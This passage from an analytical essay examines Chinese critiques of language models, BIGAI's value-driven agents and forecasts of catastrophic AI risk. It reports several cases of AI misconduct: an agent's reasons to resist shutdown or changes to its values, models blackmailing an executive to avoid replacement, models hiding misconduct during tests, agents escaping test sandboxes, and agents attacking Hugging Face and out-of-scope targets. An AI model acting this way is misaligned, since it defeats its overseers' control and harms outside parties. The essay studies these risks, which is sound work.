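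In *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, Wang Liang and Liu Yufei reject step 3. They think what people call trust in AI is reliance on expected performance. Users project feelings onto the system and cannot see how it works, so this reliance easily becomes a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong it is unclear who is responsible. They want "meaningful human control", under which a system responds to human values and moral reasons and investigators can trace its actions back to responsible people. Zhu's agents are meant to respond to values, but his argument does not address responsibility.

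Their warning about projected feelings applies to BIGAI's own agent. Tongtong looks like a small girl, and Zhu's ICLR abstract describes her as "driven by her own value system with desires and goals". People may warm to a child with desires faster than to a control panel, whether or not she is more reliable. Zhu's argument explains how a machine could gain trust, but safety depends on whether it deserves that trust.

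Step 4 is also in dispute among Chinese researchers. Lü Liyuan, Li Yanhao and colleagues (2025), in *听其言，观其行* (roughly, "Listen to what they say, watch what they do"), write that large models are showing value leanings similar to people's, and sort the ways of measuring them into four approaches. Microsoft has a research project on which values generative models have and how those values affect their behaviour. If the models do have values, the question is whether designers can make an explicit value system more dependable than the values models acquire in training.

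### An agent that keeps house for nobody

BIGAI's ValuePlanner shows how much the safety of an agent with built-in values depends on which values it is given. It chooses its own activities in a simulated home according to weights on seven values. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from robots that try to match a user's values. Its own value system lets it act without a user's supervision, and its objective is "to maximize a long-term, internal sense of well-being", meaning the agent's own well-being.

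Because the agent lives alone, its values leave out universal care and include care for others and rule-following only as part of stewardship, the upkeep of the home. If a family moved in, its values would give it a reason to vacuum but none to avoid waking a baby.

Suppose that vacuuming gains 5 on stewardship, which has a weight of 0.4, and that waking the baby would lose 4 on a value of care. The numbers are invented. Without that value, vacuuming is worth

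0.4 × 5 = 2.0,

so the agent vacuums. If the designers add care with a weight of 0.2, the total falls to

0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2,

and the agent still vacuums, because doing nothing is worth zero. Only a weight above 0.5 would stop it. Even with a weight of 0.6, a much dirtier room that offered a gain of 10 would tip the balance back, since 4.0 − 2.4 is 1.6. In a weighted sum, enough of one good can outweigh any finite harm. People treat some harms differently and will not trade them for tidiness at any price.

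The designers could forbid certain acts. ValuePlanner's planning program already checks conditions before it allows an action, and they could add the condition that nobody is asleep in the room. But they would have to think of every such condition, and Zhu's group wanted agents to have values partly to avoid writing out instructions for every case.

James Ong and Siok Siok Tan, who co-wrote a book on human-centred AI, made a similar case for values in *不同领域三人谈人本AI* (2026), an interview in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Ong imagines an AI that has to buy a cup of coffee but has no money. If it cares only about the goal, it may cheat to get the coffee, whereas a child would go back and tell her parents. Tan adds that no list of prohibitions can cover every situation, so people have to bring AI up as well as control it.

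Zhu's theory of motivation calls for values that generate goals, but his safety argument supports only values that restrain conduct. The AI in Ong's example has received an order, and its values limit how it carries the order out. It doesn't have to decide for itself that somebody ought to have coffee. An agent could firmly object to lying and stealing and still wait for instructions. If an agent also sets its own goals, people have to worry about what it wants as well as how it behaves.

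Some of Zhu's fellow critics of language models share that worry. In the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng raises the possibility that a self-evolving AI would learn to use human limitations to reach its goals. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, is less worried. He told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that designers of humanoid robots should rigidly fix some basic ethical settings but leave the robots free to evolve, with some room for unsupervised learning. It is hard to have both, because the settings are only fixed if learning can't alter them, and that limits how the robot can evolve.

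### Whether the agent would let people switch it off

The CUV framework puts health and safety among an agent's most basic values, and an agent that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist being switched off. An agent could have a reason to resist even without that value. Suppose it cares only about a clean house and expects to gain 10 units of value from the rest of the afternoon. If its owner switches it off, it gains nothing. If it can avoid being switched off by giving up 1 unit, it still gains 9.

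The same reasoning applies to changing the weights. In the previous section's example, one agent valued tidying at 3.4 and playing a game at 0.8, while another had weights that made it play. If somebody gave the first agent the second one's weights, it would spend the afternoon playing, which is a loss of 2.6 by its present weights. A capable agent that maximised its present values would therefore have a reason to prevent the change, even if the change corrected its designers' mistakes. ValuePlanner, which plans chores in a simulated home, is far too limited to reason this way. The problem would arise with the broader abilities Zhu is aiming for.

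Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has a remedy. In an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR's *TI pioneer*, he recommends machines that are never entirely certain of their goal and that act, when in doubt, in the interests of all humanity. A small calculation shows why doubt helps. Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 30 per cent chance of costing them 15. If it goes ahead, the expected result is

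0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.

If it first lets a person who knows the answer stop it, the expected result is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

An agent that is unsure what people want benefits from letting them switch it off, whereas one that is certain its action is good gains nothing by asking them and will not ask if doing so has any downside. ValuePlanner is the second kind, because its weights are fixed and it has no doubt about what matters. An agent that learned its values from people could represent uncertainty about those values, and Zhu's framework does not rule this out.

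Russell asked Zhu about control during a panel at the SafeAI 2023 conference, according to the feature that BIGAI and Peking University sponsored. Zhu answered that developers could loosen an agent's capabilities and values gradually, giving more freedom to agents that had proved safe. He compared this to how engineers once kept robots in cages and now let driverless cars use certain roads. He added that people could control agents better if they could explicitly represent the agents' cognitive architecture and understand how the agents work.

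Gradual release is sensible, but people who build agents from language models can use it too. It also works better for driving than for values, because a car on a test road shows the skill it will need on the next road, while an agent in a cage may never face the choices that matter once it is free. An agent that knew it was being tested would also have a reason to behave well until the test ended. Zhu's answer, as the feature reports it, does not cover an agent that refuses to go back into the cage.

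The feature acknowledges that an agent modelled on people could inherit their faults, since not all humans are benevolent. It expresses the hope that theory of mind will let agents follow the golden rule. The English text gives the positive version, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, while the Chinese text quotes the Confucian one, not to impose on others what you do not want yourself. Neither suits an agent whose needs differ from ours. A robot that doesn't mind noise could obey both and still wake a family at three in the morning. It would need to care about what other people want, which neither version requires if the agent consults only its own preferences.

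### Values that people can read and correct

The best defence of Zhu's approach is that explicit values are visible. Anyone can read ValuePlanner's seven weights and see that stewardship counts for more than pleasure, and an engineer can quickly change them. Nobody can read a language model's values by looking at its billions of parameters. Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao (2025), in *由“心”及“智”*, also favour building psychological mechanisms into an AI's architecture, and discuss its goals, motives, cognitive abilities and how its social behaviour develops. Their support is not fully independent, because some of their funding came from the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence, to which several of ValuePlanner's builders at BIGAI belong.

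An inspector can read ValuePlanner's seven value weights, but the system relies on a language model, the kind of network Zhu distrusts, to interpret "stewardship". The inspector could therefore approve all seven weights and still not know whether the agent would throw out a child's drawing as rubbish.

In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026), He Jifeng, a veteran Chinese computer scientist, recommends formal methods, together with explainability and traceability from the start of development. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. Such a proof could show that a planning program never breaks a written rule, but not that the rule captures what people care about, which was the problem in the example of the baby in the vacuumed room.

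People could also correct an agent by talking to it. In a 2022 *Science Robotics* paper, Zhu's research group described a game that tested two-way value alignment. A human player commanded a team of robot scouts that had to find a safe route across an unknown map. Only the player knew how important speed was compared with other goals, such as collecting resources and investigating suspicious devices. The scouts proposed moves, which the player accepted or rejected. If the player kept rejecting a fast route in favour of one that passed a suspicious device, the scouts could infer that investigation mattered more. They also explained their choices so that the player could learn how they reasoned. The researchers concluded that people and robots could reach this kind of mutual understanding in real time.

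The experiment partly answers the objection about badly chosen weights, because the robots did not have to start with the right ones. But it used a few goals, and the player could say how important each one was. Outside a game, people often find out what they value only when they have to choose, and members of a household disagree. ValuePlanner, which came out four years later, does not use this method and gets no feedback from residents.

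Values can also flow from AI to people. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue describe a process that begins with AI deceiving people about its values, continues as people hand over decisions, and ends in what they call reverse colonisation. They recommend treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance. Xia Yonghong's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly proposes "value symbiosis" based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Such recognition might worsen the problem Sun and Wang describe, since people who saw a machine as a moral partner might defer to it more. Researchers could check for this effect by measuring users' values before and after months with an agent. If agent and user grew more alike, researchers would need to find out which had changed.

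### How well trained values hold in language models

Developers now give language models values mainly by training them on people's ratings of their answers. They adjust the answers that raters dislike and hope the correction carries over to new questions. Hannas and colleagues think this cannot work reliably because such a model has no explicit "moral engine". They cite a 2024 study that gave several models the same ethical dilemmas in different languages, in which even a single model's decisions varied with the language. Russell sees a fault in the ratings themselves. He told ERR that training has taught chatbots to please users by giving the answers they expect, even when those answers are false.

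Experiments in 2025 supported these doubts. Jan Betley and others trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave people. It did this in about a fifth of its replies to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The result suggests that a language model's skills and values are so closely linked that narrow training in one can damage the other. This is a good argument for keeping V, the agent's values, separate from U, its skills, as Zhu wants.

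A test that Anthropic published in June 2025 is less helpful to his argument. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. When the models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, many of them threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in ordinary use. Even so, models trained to be helpful and harmless acted badly once they had something to protect, and an agent with goals of its own would always have something to protect.

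Global Times also quotes Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, who says that finding and fixing weaknesses after release is "becoming increasingly inadequate". Dong points out that some models have already proved able to attack computer systems on their own. His company sells safety services, but He Jifeng, who does not, agrees that developers should build trustworthiness in from the start.

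These findings show that language models follow their trained values inconsistently. They do not show that agents with explicit values are more consistent, because BIGAI has not put its agents through comparable tests. It could place ValuePlanner in a home with people, offer it large gains for deceiving them, and count how often it did so. Running the same test on an otherwise identical agent without value weights would show whether the weights made any difference.

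### Harmless preconceptions and harmful prejudice

The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin thinks that language models cannot become aligned with people at all, and bases this on how people handle their own biases. His 2025 article on DeepSeek starts from the fact that users disagree, so "human values" is not a single target. He compares two alignment strategies to Chinese dynasties. DeepSeek resembles the Zhou, whose kings left much to regional lords, because users can install the model themselves and retrain it to suit their own values, but this also lets malicious users strip out the safeguards. ChatGPT resembles the centralised Qin because the company decides for everyone, which imposes one crude set of values on every culture.

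Xu wants a system that protects cultural diversity and still excludes extreme ideas, striking the balance that each situation calls for, as Aristotle thought practical wisdom does. He supports his claim that present models fail at this with conversations of his own:

| Request | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a novelist's phrase for village girls standing in a "cluster" (簇) | Replied that cultures differ in how much personal space people like | Explained the image of plants growing close together and compared it with ancient poetry |
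| Continue a story set at the end of the Han dynasty | Avoided demeaning a vulnerable group | Made the group villainous for dramatic effect until Xu objected |
| Advise a single woman whose parents want her to marry soon | Not reported | Told her that her present life is right if she wakes up looking forward to the day |

Xu calls the marriage advice typically Western and liberal because it left out any duty to raise children, and he infers that liberal views dominate Chinese online writing on marriage. But he had presented himself as a woman with a good income, her own home and no hurry to marry, so the model may have fitted its advice to her. One conversation per topic is also little evidence. In a 2023 book, Xu had already reported ChatGPT's clumsy reply about the girls, but he tested DeepSeek on the phrase in February 2025. The difference between the two models' replies may reflect two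 years of progress as much as a difference between cultures.

His theoretical argument is more interesting than the tests:

1. People classify unfamiliar things quickly to save mental effort, and this is often useful. In research by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, German students who knew little about American cities ranked their populations better than American students did, simply by going by which names they recognised.
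2. Such a preconception becomes a prejudice when somebody keeps it in the face of striking counterexamples.
3. To tell the two apart, a system must therefore follow how a belief responds to evidence. The words that express the belief are not enough.
4. Training on internet text strips statements of their original context, and developers then filter out prejudice by its wording.
5. Language models therefore suppress some harmless preconceptions, let some prejudices through, and correct themselves only when a user prompts them.

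Xu blames behaviourism, which looks only at outward behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons by rewarding the right movement, and Xu sees adjusting a network's parameters as the same method in digital form. He cites an experiment by Zhou Kankan and others in which most of the image-text matching models tested, now several generations old, kept a stereotype even when a picture contradicted it.

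Xu prefers functionalism, which explains a mental state by its role among other states. A functionalist machine would have separate modules, including a long-term memory that recorded where each piece of information came from and how far to trust the source. Xu thinks people can learn a lot from one case because they give it a high weight. In the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, for example, the general Zhang Fei dismisses the strategist Zhuge Liang as a rustic until a single brilliant victory changes his mind. Xu takes most of his design from Yann LeCun, whose proposed system has modules for perception, prediction, cost, planning, short-term memory and overall control. LeCun's prototypes mainly process images, but prejudice needs abstract language, so Xu would add a reasoning system by Pei Wang of Temple University.

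Wang's system, NARS, attaches two numbers to each belief. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ the part in favour, then the frequency f and the confidence c are

f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + 1).

A system that has seen nine couriers, all in a hurry, has f = 1 and c = 0.9 for the belief that couriers hurry. One unhurried courier lowers f only to 0.9. A change of mind like Zhang Fei's would require the system to count the new case as nine, which would lower f to 0.5. How much a belief changes therefore depends mostly on the weights given to sources, and Xu says that these differ between societies, so that one person trusts her father most and another her teacher. His mechanism is meant to remove prejudice, but it would produce prejudice if the most trusted source were a bigot, because the system would keep the beliefs he taught it and discount whatever his victims report.

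Xu's definition also fits factual beliefs better than values. Someone who believes that couriers are rude should revise that belief after meeting polite ones, but we don't call someone prejudiced for still believing that torture is wrong after hearing of a case in which it worked. An aligned agent needs commitments of this kind, and Xu doesn't explain how to tell them from stubbornness. He also doesn't report giving his three requests to NARS or any other functionalist system.

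### Whose values

Hannas and colleagues take a darker view of Zhu's programme. They credit him with a theory of motivation and a proposal for safety, but they also see a political benefit. They write that China's rulers fear large models will subvert the autocracy, whereas an AI "driven by socialist Party values" would stay within comfortable bounds and reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever".

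Hannas and his co-authors cite no source for that sentence. They base it on their surrounding argument that statistical models are hard to censor, that Beijing regulated generative AI early, in 2023, and that BIGAI has state backing. They also rely on Zhu's remark about fields vital to the national economy and people's livelihood, from which they conclude that values must ensure that AI "meets the needs of the nation and the people". The Chinese expression usually translated this way is a stock phrase for essential sectors such as energy and health, so Zhu may have meant only that hospitals and power grids need reliable software. The passages they quote mention neither the Party nor socialism. By their own account, Zhu's safety proposal is for the agent's values to match those of its users, who need not be officials. Hannas, the lead author, was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source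 analysis of China, and the study recommends closer American monitoring of Chinese AI.

Zhu's other texts do not settle the question. BIGAI's stated mission is to benefit humanity, and its most advanced values include democracy and the rule of law. Both terms are also among the Party's core socialist values, where their meanings differ from those a Western liberal would give them. The highest level of value in the Tong Test concerns a group's values, but the test does not specify which group. Zhu calls Chinese teachings about the heart "crucial" to making AI beneficial, and Cai reported that Zhu had called for an end to following Western paths. A Confucian scholar who dislikes the Party could agree with him on both points.

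Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race*, a commentary published in May 2026, presents the same idea as a business opportunity. According to Caixin's digest, limits on data and computing power are holding language models back, while value-driven agents could give China a second source of growth and would suit medicine and law because they are explainable. In August 2025, BIGAI and a Shanghai venture-capital firm opened an incubator whose start-ups work on problems such as protein discovery and railway inspection. The digest does not mention state ideology, but this is weak evidence against the reading by Hannas and colleagues, since a commentary written to attract business would have little reason to bring it up.

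China's 2023 rules already require public generative AI services to uphold core socialist values, and companies comply with language models, so the state does not need Zhu's architecture to influence what AI says. An explicit value system could make control easier, however, because a censor could read and change an agent's value weights just as a safety inspector could, and changing a weight is quicker than changing a trained network.

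Xu's article shows how political values can be built into an agent without any mention of the Party. He wants AI to filter out extreme and harmful ideas, such as anti-humanitarianism, xenophobia, terrorism, separatism and subversion. He chose these by their content, although he defines prejudice by how a person responds to evidence. Chinese courts have convicted peaceful critics of inciting subversion, including Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in prison. An agent with Xu's list built in would have agreed with the court that Liu was inciting subversion.

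Private designers face the same question on a smaller scale. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will refuse, and Zhang and colleagues decided that a household agent did not need universal care. A family that bought such an agent would need to know which values it had, who chose them, and whether the manufacturer or a government could change its weights after the sale.

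## What the critiques imply for the timing and form of catastrophic risk

A catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse AI or because an AI acts on its own. It does not include smaller harms, such as a household robot with badly chosen values waking a baby or throwing away a child's drawing. If language models are not a path to general intelligence, it follows that catastrophe is a long way off only if nothing else will produce general intelligence soon and AI cannot be catastrophic until it is general. Several of the Chinese critics have made statements that count against the second premise.

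### What the critics say about catastrophe

Zhang Yaqin thinks general intelligence is distant and that AI could threaten human survival. Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, set out his views in an unsigned text in 2024. The speaker is evidently Zhang, since he recalls starting a series of international safety dialogues with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. He thought real general intelligence might take ten or even twenty years. He expected large models to become more dangerous as finance, armies and decision-making systems came to rely on them, and he compared the worst outcome to nuclear weapons and pandemics.

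Zhang gives no date for a catastrophe. He says AI is still at an early stage, so people can still change its direction, and he therefore treats the ten or twenty years as time to prepare. He also wants governments involved from the start, because regulation that waits for the technology to mature may come too late.

Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces Huang Tiejun's views to a 2015 article about a machine "superbrain". His forecast for general intelligence has stayed near 2045. In 2024 he expected that within twenty years AI would be able to do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster. He compares some of the dangers to the first atomic bomb, which alarmed people at once, and others to chemical fertiliser, whose pollution built up gradually. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on models larger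 than GPT-4, but by 2025 he preferred building stronger defences to slowing the technology down.

Huang also co-wrote an early Chinese paper on the dangers of general intelligence, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), which traces them to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine consciousness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not think that improving narrow AI would be enough to produce general intelligence, and they looked to brain research for a better design. This was a version of the critique, but they still warned that an AI that had overtaken people in every ability might stop obeying them, and that its behaviour in early tests would be a poor guide to its later conduct. Their remedies are less convincing. Logogram points out that they propose evolutionary algorithms to instil human values,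 then call this extremely difficult and fall back on copying a whole brain.

Zeng Yi sounds more alarmed than either, although he gives no date. In an interview with People's Daily in January 2026, he distinguished general AI, a tool with abilities near the human level, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and might become conscious. He fears that a superintelligence's greater ability would turn a slight mismatch between its goals and human values into a disaster. He expects training on human feedback to fail at that level and would rather slow down than hurry. As evidence, he cited research in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. He said that if even general AI does this, superintelligence is more worrying still. He was counting language models as general AI, which Zhu says they are not.

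Zhu Songchun treats extermination by AI as a story that marketing has spread, though he accepts the need for regulation. His best-known speeches and interviews give no date for general intelligence or a loss of control, and his theory does not imply a late one. In March 2024 he told reporters that Tongtong was a prototype of a general agent and was improving quickly, according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). Someone who believed him about both language models and Tongtong could expect general intelligence to be developed in Beijing quite soon.

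The Chinese authorities take loss of control more seriously than Zhu's remarks suggest. Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a 2024 safety framework, produced under the internet regulator's guidance, could not rule out AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the authorities released the third edition on 14 September 2026.

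### Whether AI has to be general to be dangerous

Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua scientist who closed the AGI-Next summit, said in 2022 that control and intelligence are separate problems. People had expected to lose control of robots only when they neared human intelligence, he said, but had lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks, and his examples of harm included biased algorithms and fraud with faked voices and faces. He dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. Logogram notes that he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards.

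Zeng makes a similar point in his slides, where he asks what to do about machines that seem intelligent but are not, and that may be very risky. *中國人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, offers an explanation. It splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters and argues that many of the risks of AI come from a mismatch between 能, what a system can do, and 智, its understanding. If that is right, Zhu's critique that language models have 能 without 智 is a reason to worry more about them.

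Two events in 2026 tested the inference that AI that is not general is not dangerous. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

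By Zhu's definition, these agents were not generally intelligent, because people had given them their task. They still took steps nobody had requested, worked together and harmed an outsider. Zhu could reasonably say that agents with good values would have stopped. If so, a system's lack of values both keeps it from being general, by his definition, and makes it more dangerous.

On 1 September, in a post titled *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework for dangerous abilities. OpenAI said it would let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities. That same week, ARC Prize published Astra's high scores on its unfamiliar games but declined to call the model generally intelligent. Both judgments could be correct, since one is about hacking ability and the other is about general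 intelligence.

Zhu has criticised companies for advertising their own power, and a company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion. The British government's AI Security Institute provided a partial check by testing a pre-release version of Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, went beyond its limits too, getting around the sealed environment in which the same institute was testing it in August.

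None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack lasted about three days. They show that a system can act harmfully outside its instructions without being general. They provide less evidence about whether such a system could cause mass death or permanently escape human control.

If Zhu's critique is correct, it is probably more reassuring about loss of control than about misuse. A person who misuses AI supplies the goal, the judgment and much of the planning, so the system needs only one dangerous skill. To escape human control for good, an AI would have to gain resources, anticipate opponents and cope with many unfamiliar situations. Zhu predicts that language models will fail at this kind of open-ended activity.

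### How the definition moves the date

Forecasts of general intelligence in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are answering different questions:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
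| Zhang Yaqin, 2024 | "Real" general intelligence | 2034–2044 |
| Huang Tiejun, 2024 | AI that can do anything people can do, much faster | About 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters. About 1,800 people answered one of these two questions and about 1,900 answered the other, and the dates come from a July 2026 list. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). It defines a top professional as one at the 90th percentile.

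The institute's dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that general intelligence exists. The panel put the chance of this at 80 per cent. The median expert's figures therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although multiplying two medians is only an approximation.

The gap comes partly from definitions and partly from the two organisations asking different people. The two Metaculus questions are easier to compare because both groups come from the same website. Making the tests harder and adding a physical task moved the date by about four years. The remaining difference between Metaculus and the expert panel probably reflects the panel's broad definition and its members' greater caution. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

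Unlike Zhu's definition, none of these requires an agent to set its own goals. A later version of Tongtong could meet his definition and still be useless to a law firm, so a forecast based on it could be earlier or later than any date in the table. For catastrophic risk, it is more useful to ask when a system will have particular abilities, such as running a cyberattack without help or surviving attempts to shut it down. Zhang Yaqin's proposals for regulation take this approach, as they are based on specific abilities and red lines.

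### What confidence in the critique is worth

A simple sum shows how much the critique should change an estimate. Fix one definition of general intelligence, and suppose that it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if the critique is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. These numbers are only illustrative. For someone whose confidence in the critique is c, the overall chance is

P = 0.05c + 0.50(1 − c).

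With 70 per cent confidence this gives

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.185,

and with 30 per cent confidence it gives

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.365.

Someone who is fairly sure the critics are right should still assign a probability of nearly one in five. Even at 90 per cent confidence, the probability is 9.5 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the critique is wrong.

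The sum treats "the critique" as one claim, although its versions have different consequences for timing. The 5 per cent suits the claim that the whole architecture is wrong. It suits the view that language models need additional components much less well, because developers could add those components by 2030. Suppose that the 70 per cent divides into 20 per cent for the architecture claim and 50 per cent for the component claim, and that the component claim leaves a 35 per cent chance. The total becomes

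0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.335.

This person has the same 70 per cent confidence that language models are not enough, but her estimate has risen from 18.5 to 33.5 per cent.

Catastrophe needs one more step, because AI that is not general can also do harm. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 10 per cent if general intelligence arrives by then and 2 per cent if it doesn't. For the person with 70 per cent confidence in the original sum, the chance is

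0.185 × 0.10 + 0.815 × 0.02 = 0.035,

and for the person with 30 per cent confidence it is

0.365 × 0.10 + 0.635 × 0.02 = 0.049.

The first person thinks general intelligence by 2030 is about half as likely as the second does, but thinks a catastrophe is only about 30 per cent less likely. If AI that was not general could do no catastrophic harm, the first person's estimate of catastrophe would also be half the second's. How reassuring the critique is depends heavily on the 2 per cent risk assigned to AI that is not general. That figure concerns current and near-term systems, which the critique does not address.

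### If language models stall

If adding data, computing power and training brought smaller and smaller gains until developers gave up, general intelligence would have to wait for another method. Estimates such as Zhang Yaqin's would then look reasonable. But existing models would keep their abilities and become cheaper and easier to obtain. Reuters notes that people can modify and redistribute open-weight models, whose parameters are public, with little oversight. Harm would probably come from misuse, in hacking, fraud and political manipulation. Defenders would at least face a fixed set of abilities and could gradually catch up.

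Progress could also restart abruptly. If it stalled, the data centres built for language models would remain, and whoever found a better method could use them at once. Rivals could soon follow. Yao Shunyu of Tencent told the AGI-Next summit that Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months once it has been shown to work. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he added that they then need very few chips to do better. A quiet decade followed by such a jump would give less warning than steady progress.

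The Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng argued in *中国社会科学* (2025), a leading Chinese social-science journal, that AI does not advance smoothly from narrow to general to superintelligent. He compares its development to a rock that has cracked but not split. One of the breaks he identifies is AI's change from a tool into an agent. Because these breaks are changes in what AI is, not in how fast it improves, his argument doesn't predict a jump in capability. It does give a reason to monitor what systems are allowed to do as well as how well they score on benchmarks.

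The absence of general intelligence in 2030 would be weaker support for the critics than they might claim. On the figures in the sum, someone who had 30 per cent confidence in the critique should raise it to

(0.3 × 0.95) / 0.635 = 0.45,

and someone at 70 per cent should move to 82 per cent. People who expected an early arrival had already allowed a 50 per cent chance that it would take longer.

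### If the value-driven route succeeds

This case is the hardest to time, because the only measure of progress is the age that BIGAI assigns to Tongtong. Zhu put it at three or four in early 2024. The Guardian's *‘I have to do it’* (2025) reports that BIGAI claimed an age of five or six for version 2.0 in March 2025. In a demonstration, Tongtong avoided places that another agent had already searched for a toy, and stood on a cushion to reach a remote control. BIGAI again claimed an age of five or six for version 3.0 a year later, so the ages cannot support a forecast. The earlier rate of two years of growth in fourteen months would have put Tongtong at eighteen in about 2032.

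An agent that matured as a child does would give people years of warning. They could watch it move from caring about its own comfort to caring about individuals and then about groups, and stop its development if something went wrong. This applies only to the first such agent, because its makers could copy the finished software without repeating that development. Tests of language models would give no warning, since progress would be happening in a different kind of system, so outsiders would need access to the agent itself. Zhu told Yuan that the Tong Test could help solve problems in AI safety and governance, but it can do so only if people outside BIGAI can run it and publish the results.

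The likely form of harm would also shift from misuse towards loss of control. An agent with firm values might refuse to help a criminal, but one with slightly wrong values would pose the danger Zeng describes.

A government could also use value-driven agents to control people. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, report that Zhu presented the social simulator in October 2024 as a tool for "social governance through early warning and analysis", with uses that include monitoring how people move through a city. They believe that its designers build in values partly to protect the Communist Party's priorities, though Zhu has not said this. If such a system worked, a few people might keep control of AI while everyone else permanently lost the ability to challenge them.

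### If engineers combine the two

A combined system could arrive sooner than a purely value-driven one, because many of its parts already exist. A simple example is BIGAI's ValuePlanner, which uses seven weights to steer a language model. Zhu's institute has also become more open to the technology he criticises. The Guardian reports that David Mumford, who supervised Zhu at Harvard, visited Beijing in 2023 and urged him to build a large deep-learning team. Zhu has since let his students use transformers for some tasks, and he told the newspaper that such methods "have their place".

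Zhang Yaqin expects a still more powerful combination of abilities. The Tsinghua AIR text lists among current trends agents that plan their own tasks, write code, use tools and improve their own next version. An agent with lasting goals that could also upgrade itself would shorten every timeline that assumes human researchers do the work. The critique gives little reason to rule this out, because a component does not have to be a general intelligence to help build one.

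This case could also produce the least visible warning signs. Adding goals, a memory and a loop that keeps the system running would not change the language model's own test scores. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the number of agents matters too. Hundreds of agents shared what they had learned, which testing one agent at a time would have missed. Evaluators would have to test the complete system, with as many copies running as its owner planned to use.

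An agent that combined a language model with a value system would have the dangers of both. The language model would give it skills useful to criminals, such as finding flaws in software, and the value system would keep it acting after the user had left. If the value system's weights were wrong, the agent could use everything the model knows to pursue the wrong goals.

### If the critique is wrong

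If developers can reach general intelligence mainly by improving language models, the Metaculus dates are more plausible than the critics' own. Warning signs would be plentiful, since governments, companies and independent groups test these models constantly, but there might be little time to act on them. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, leapt in only six months.

Zhu predicts that language models will fail in open environments, and evidence against that prediction could serve as a warning. If a model ran a household or a small business for months and handled new problems as well as a person would, readers of Zhu should become much less confident in his critique and more worried about the near future. They should agree on the test in advance, because otherwise a sceptic could explain away each success until it was too late to act.

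If the critiques are wrong and large language models do lead to general intelligence, the main danger would be loss of control over systems whose values come from training that nobody fully understands. Confidence in the critiques would increase that danger, because governments and companies would have put off preparing. Preparing for general intelligence that large language models never reach would cost money and somewhat delay useful products, but it would leave people more ready for misuse and for whatever method came next.

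### Whether rules based on computing power would still work

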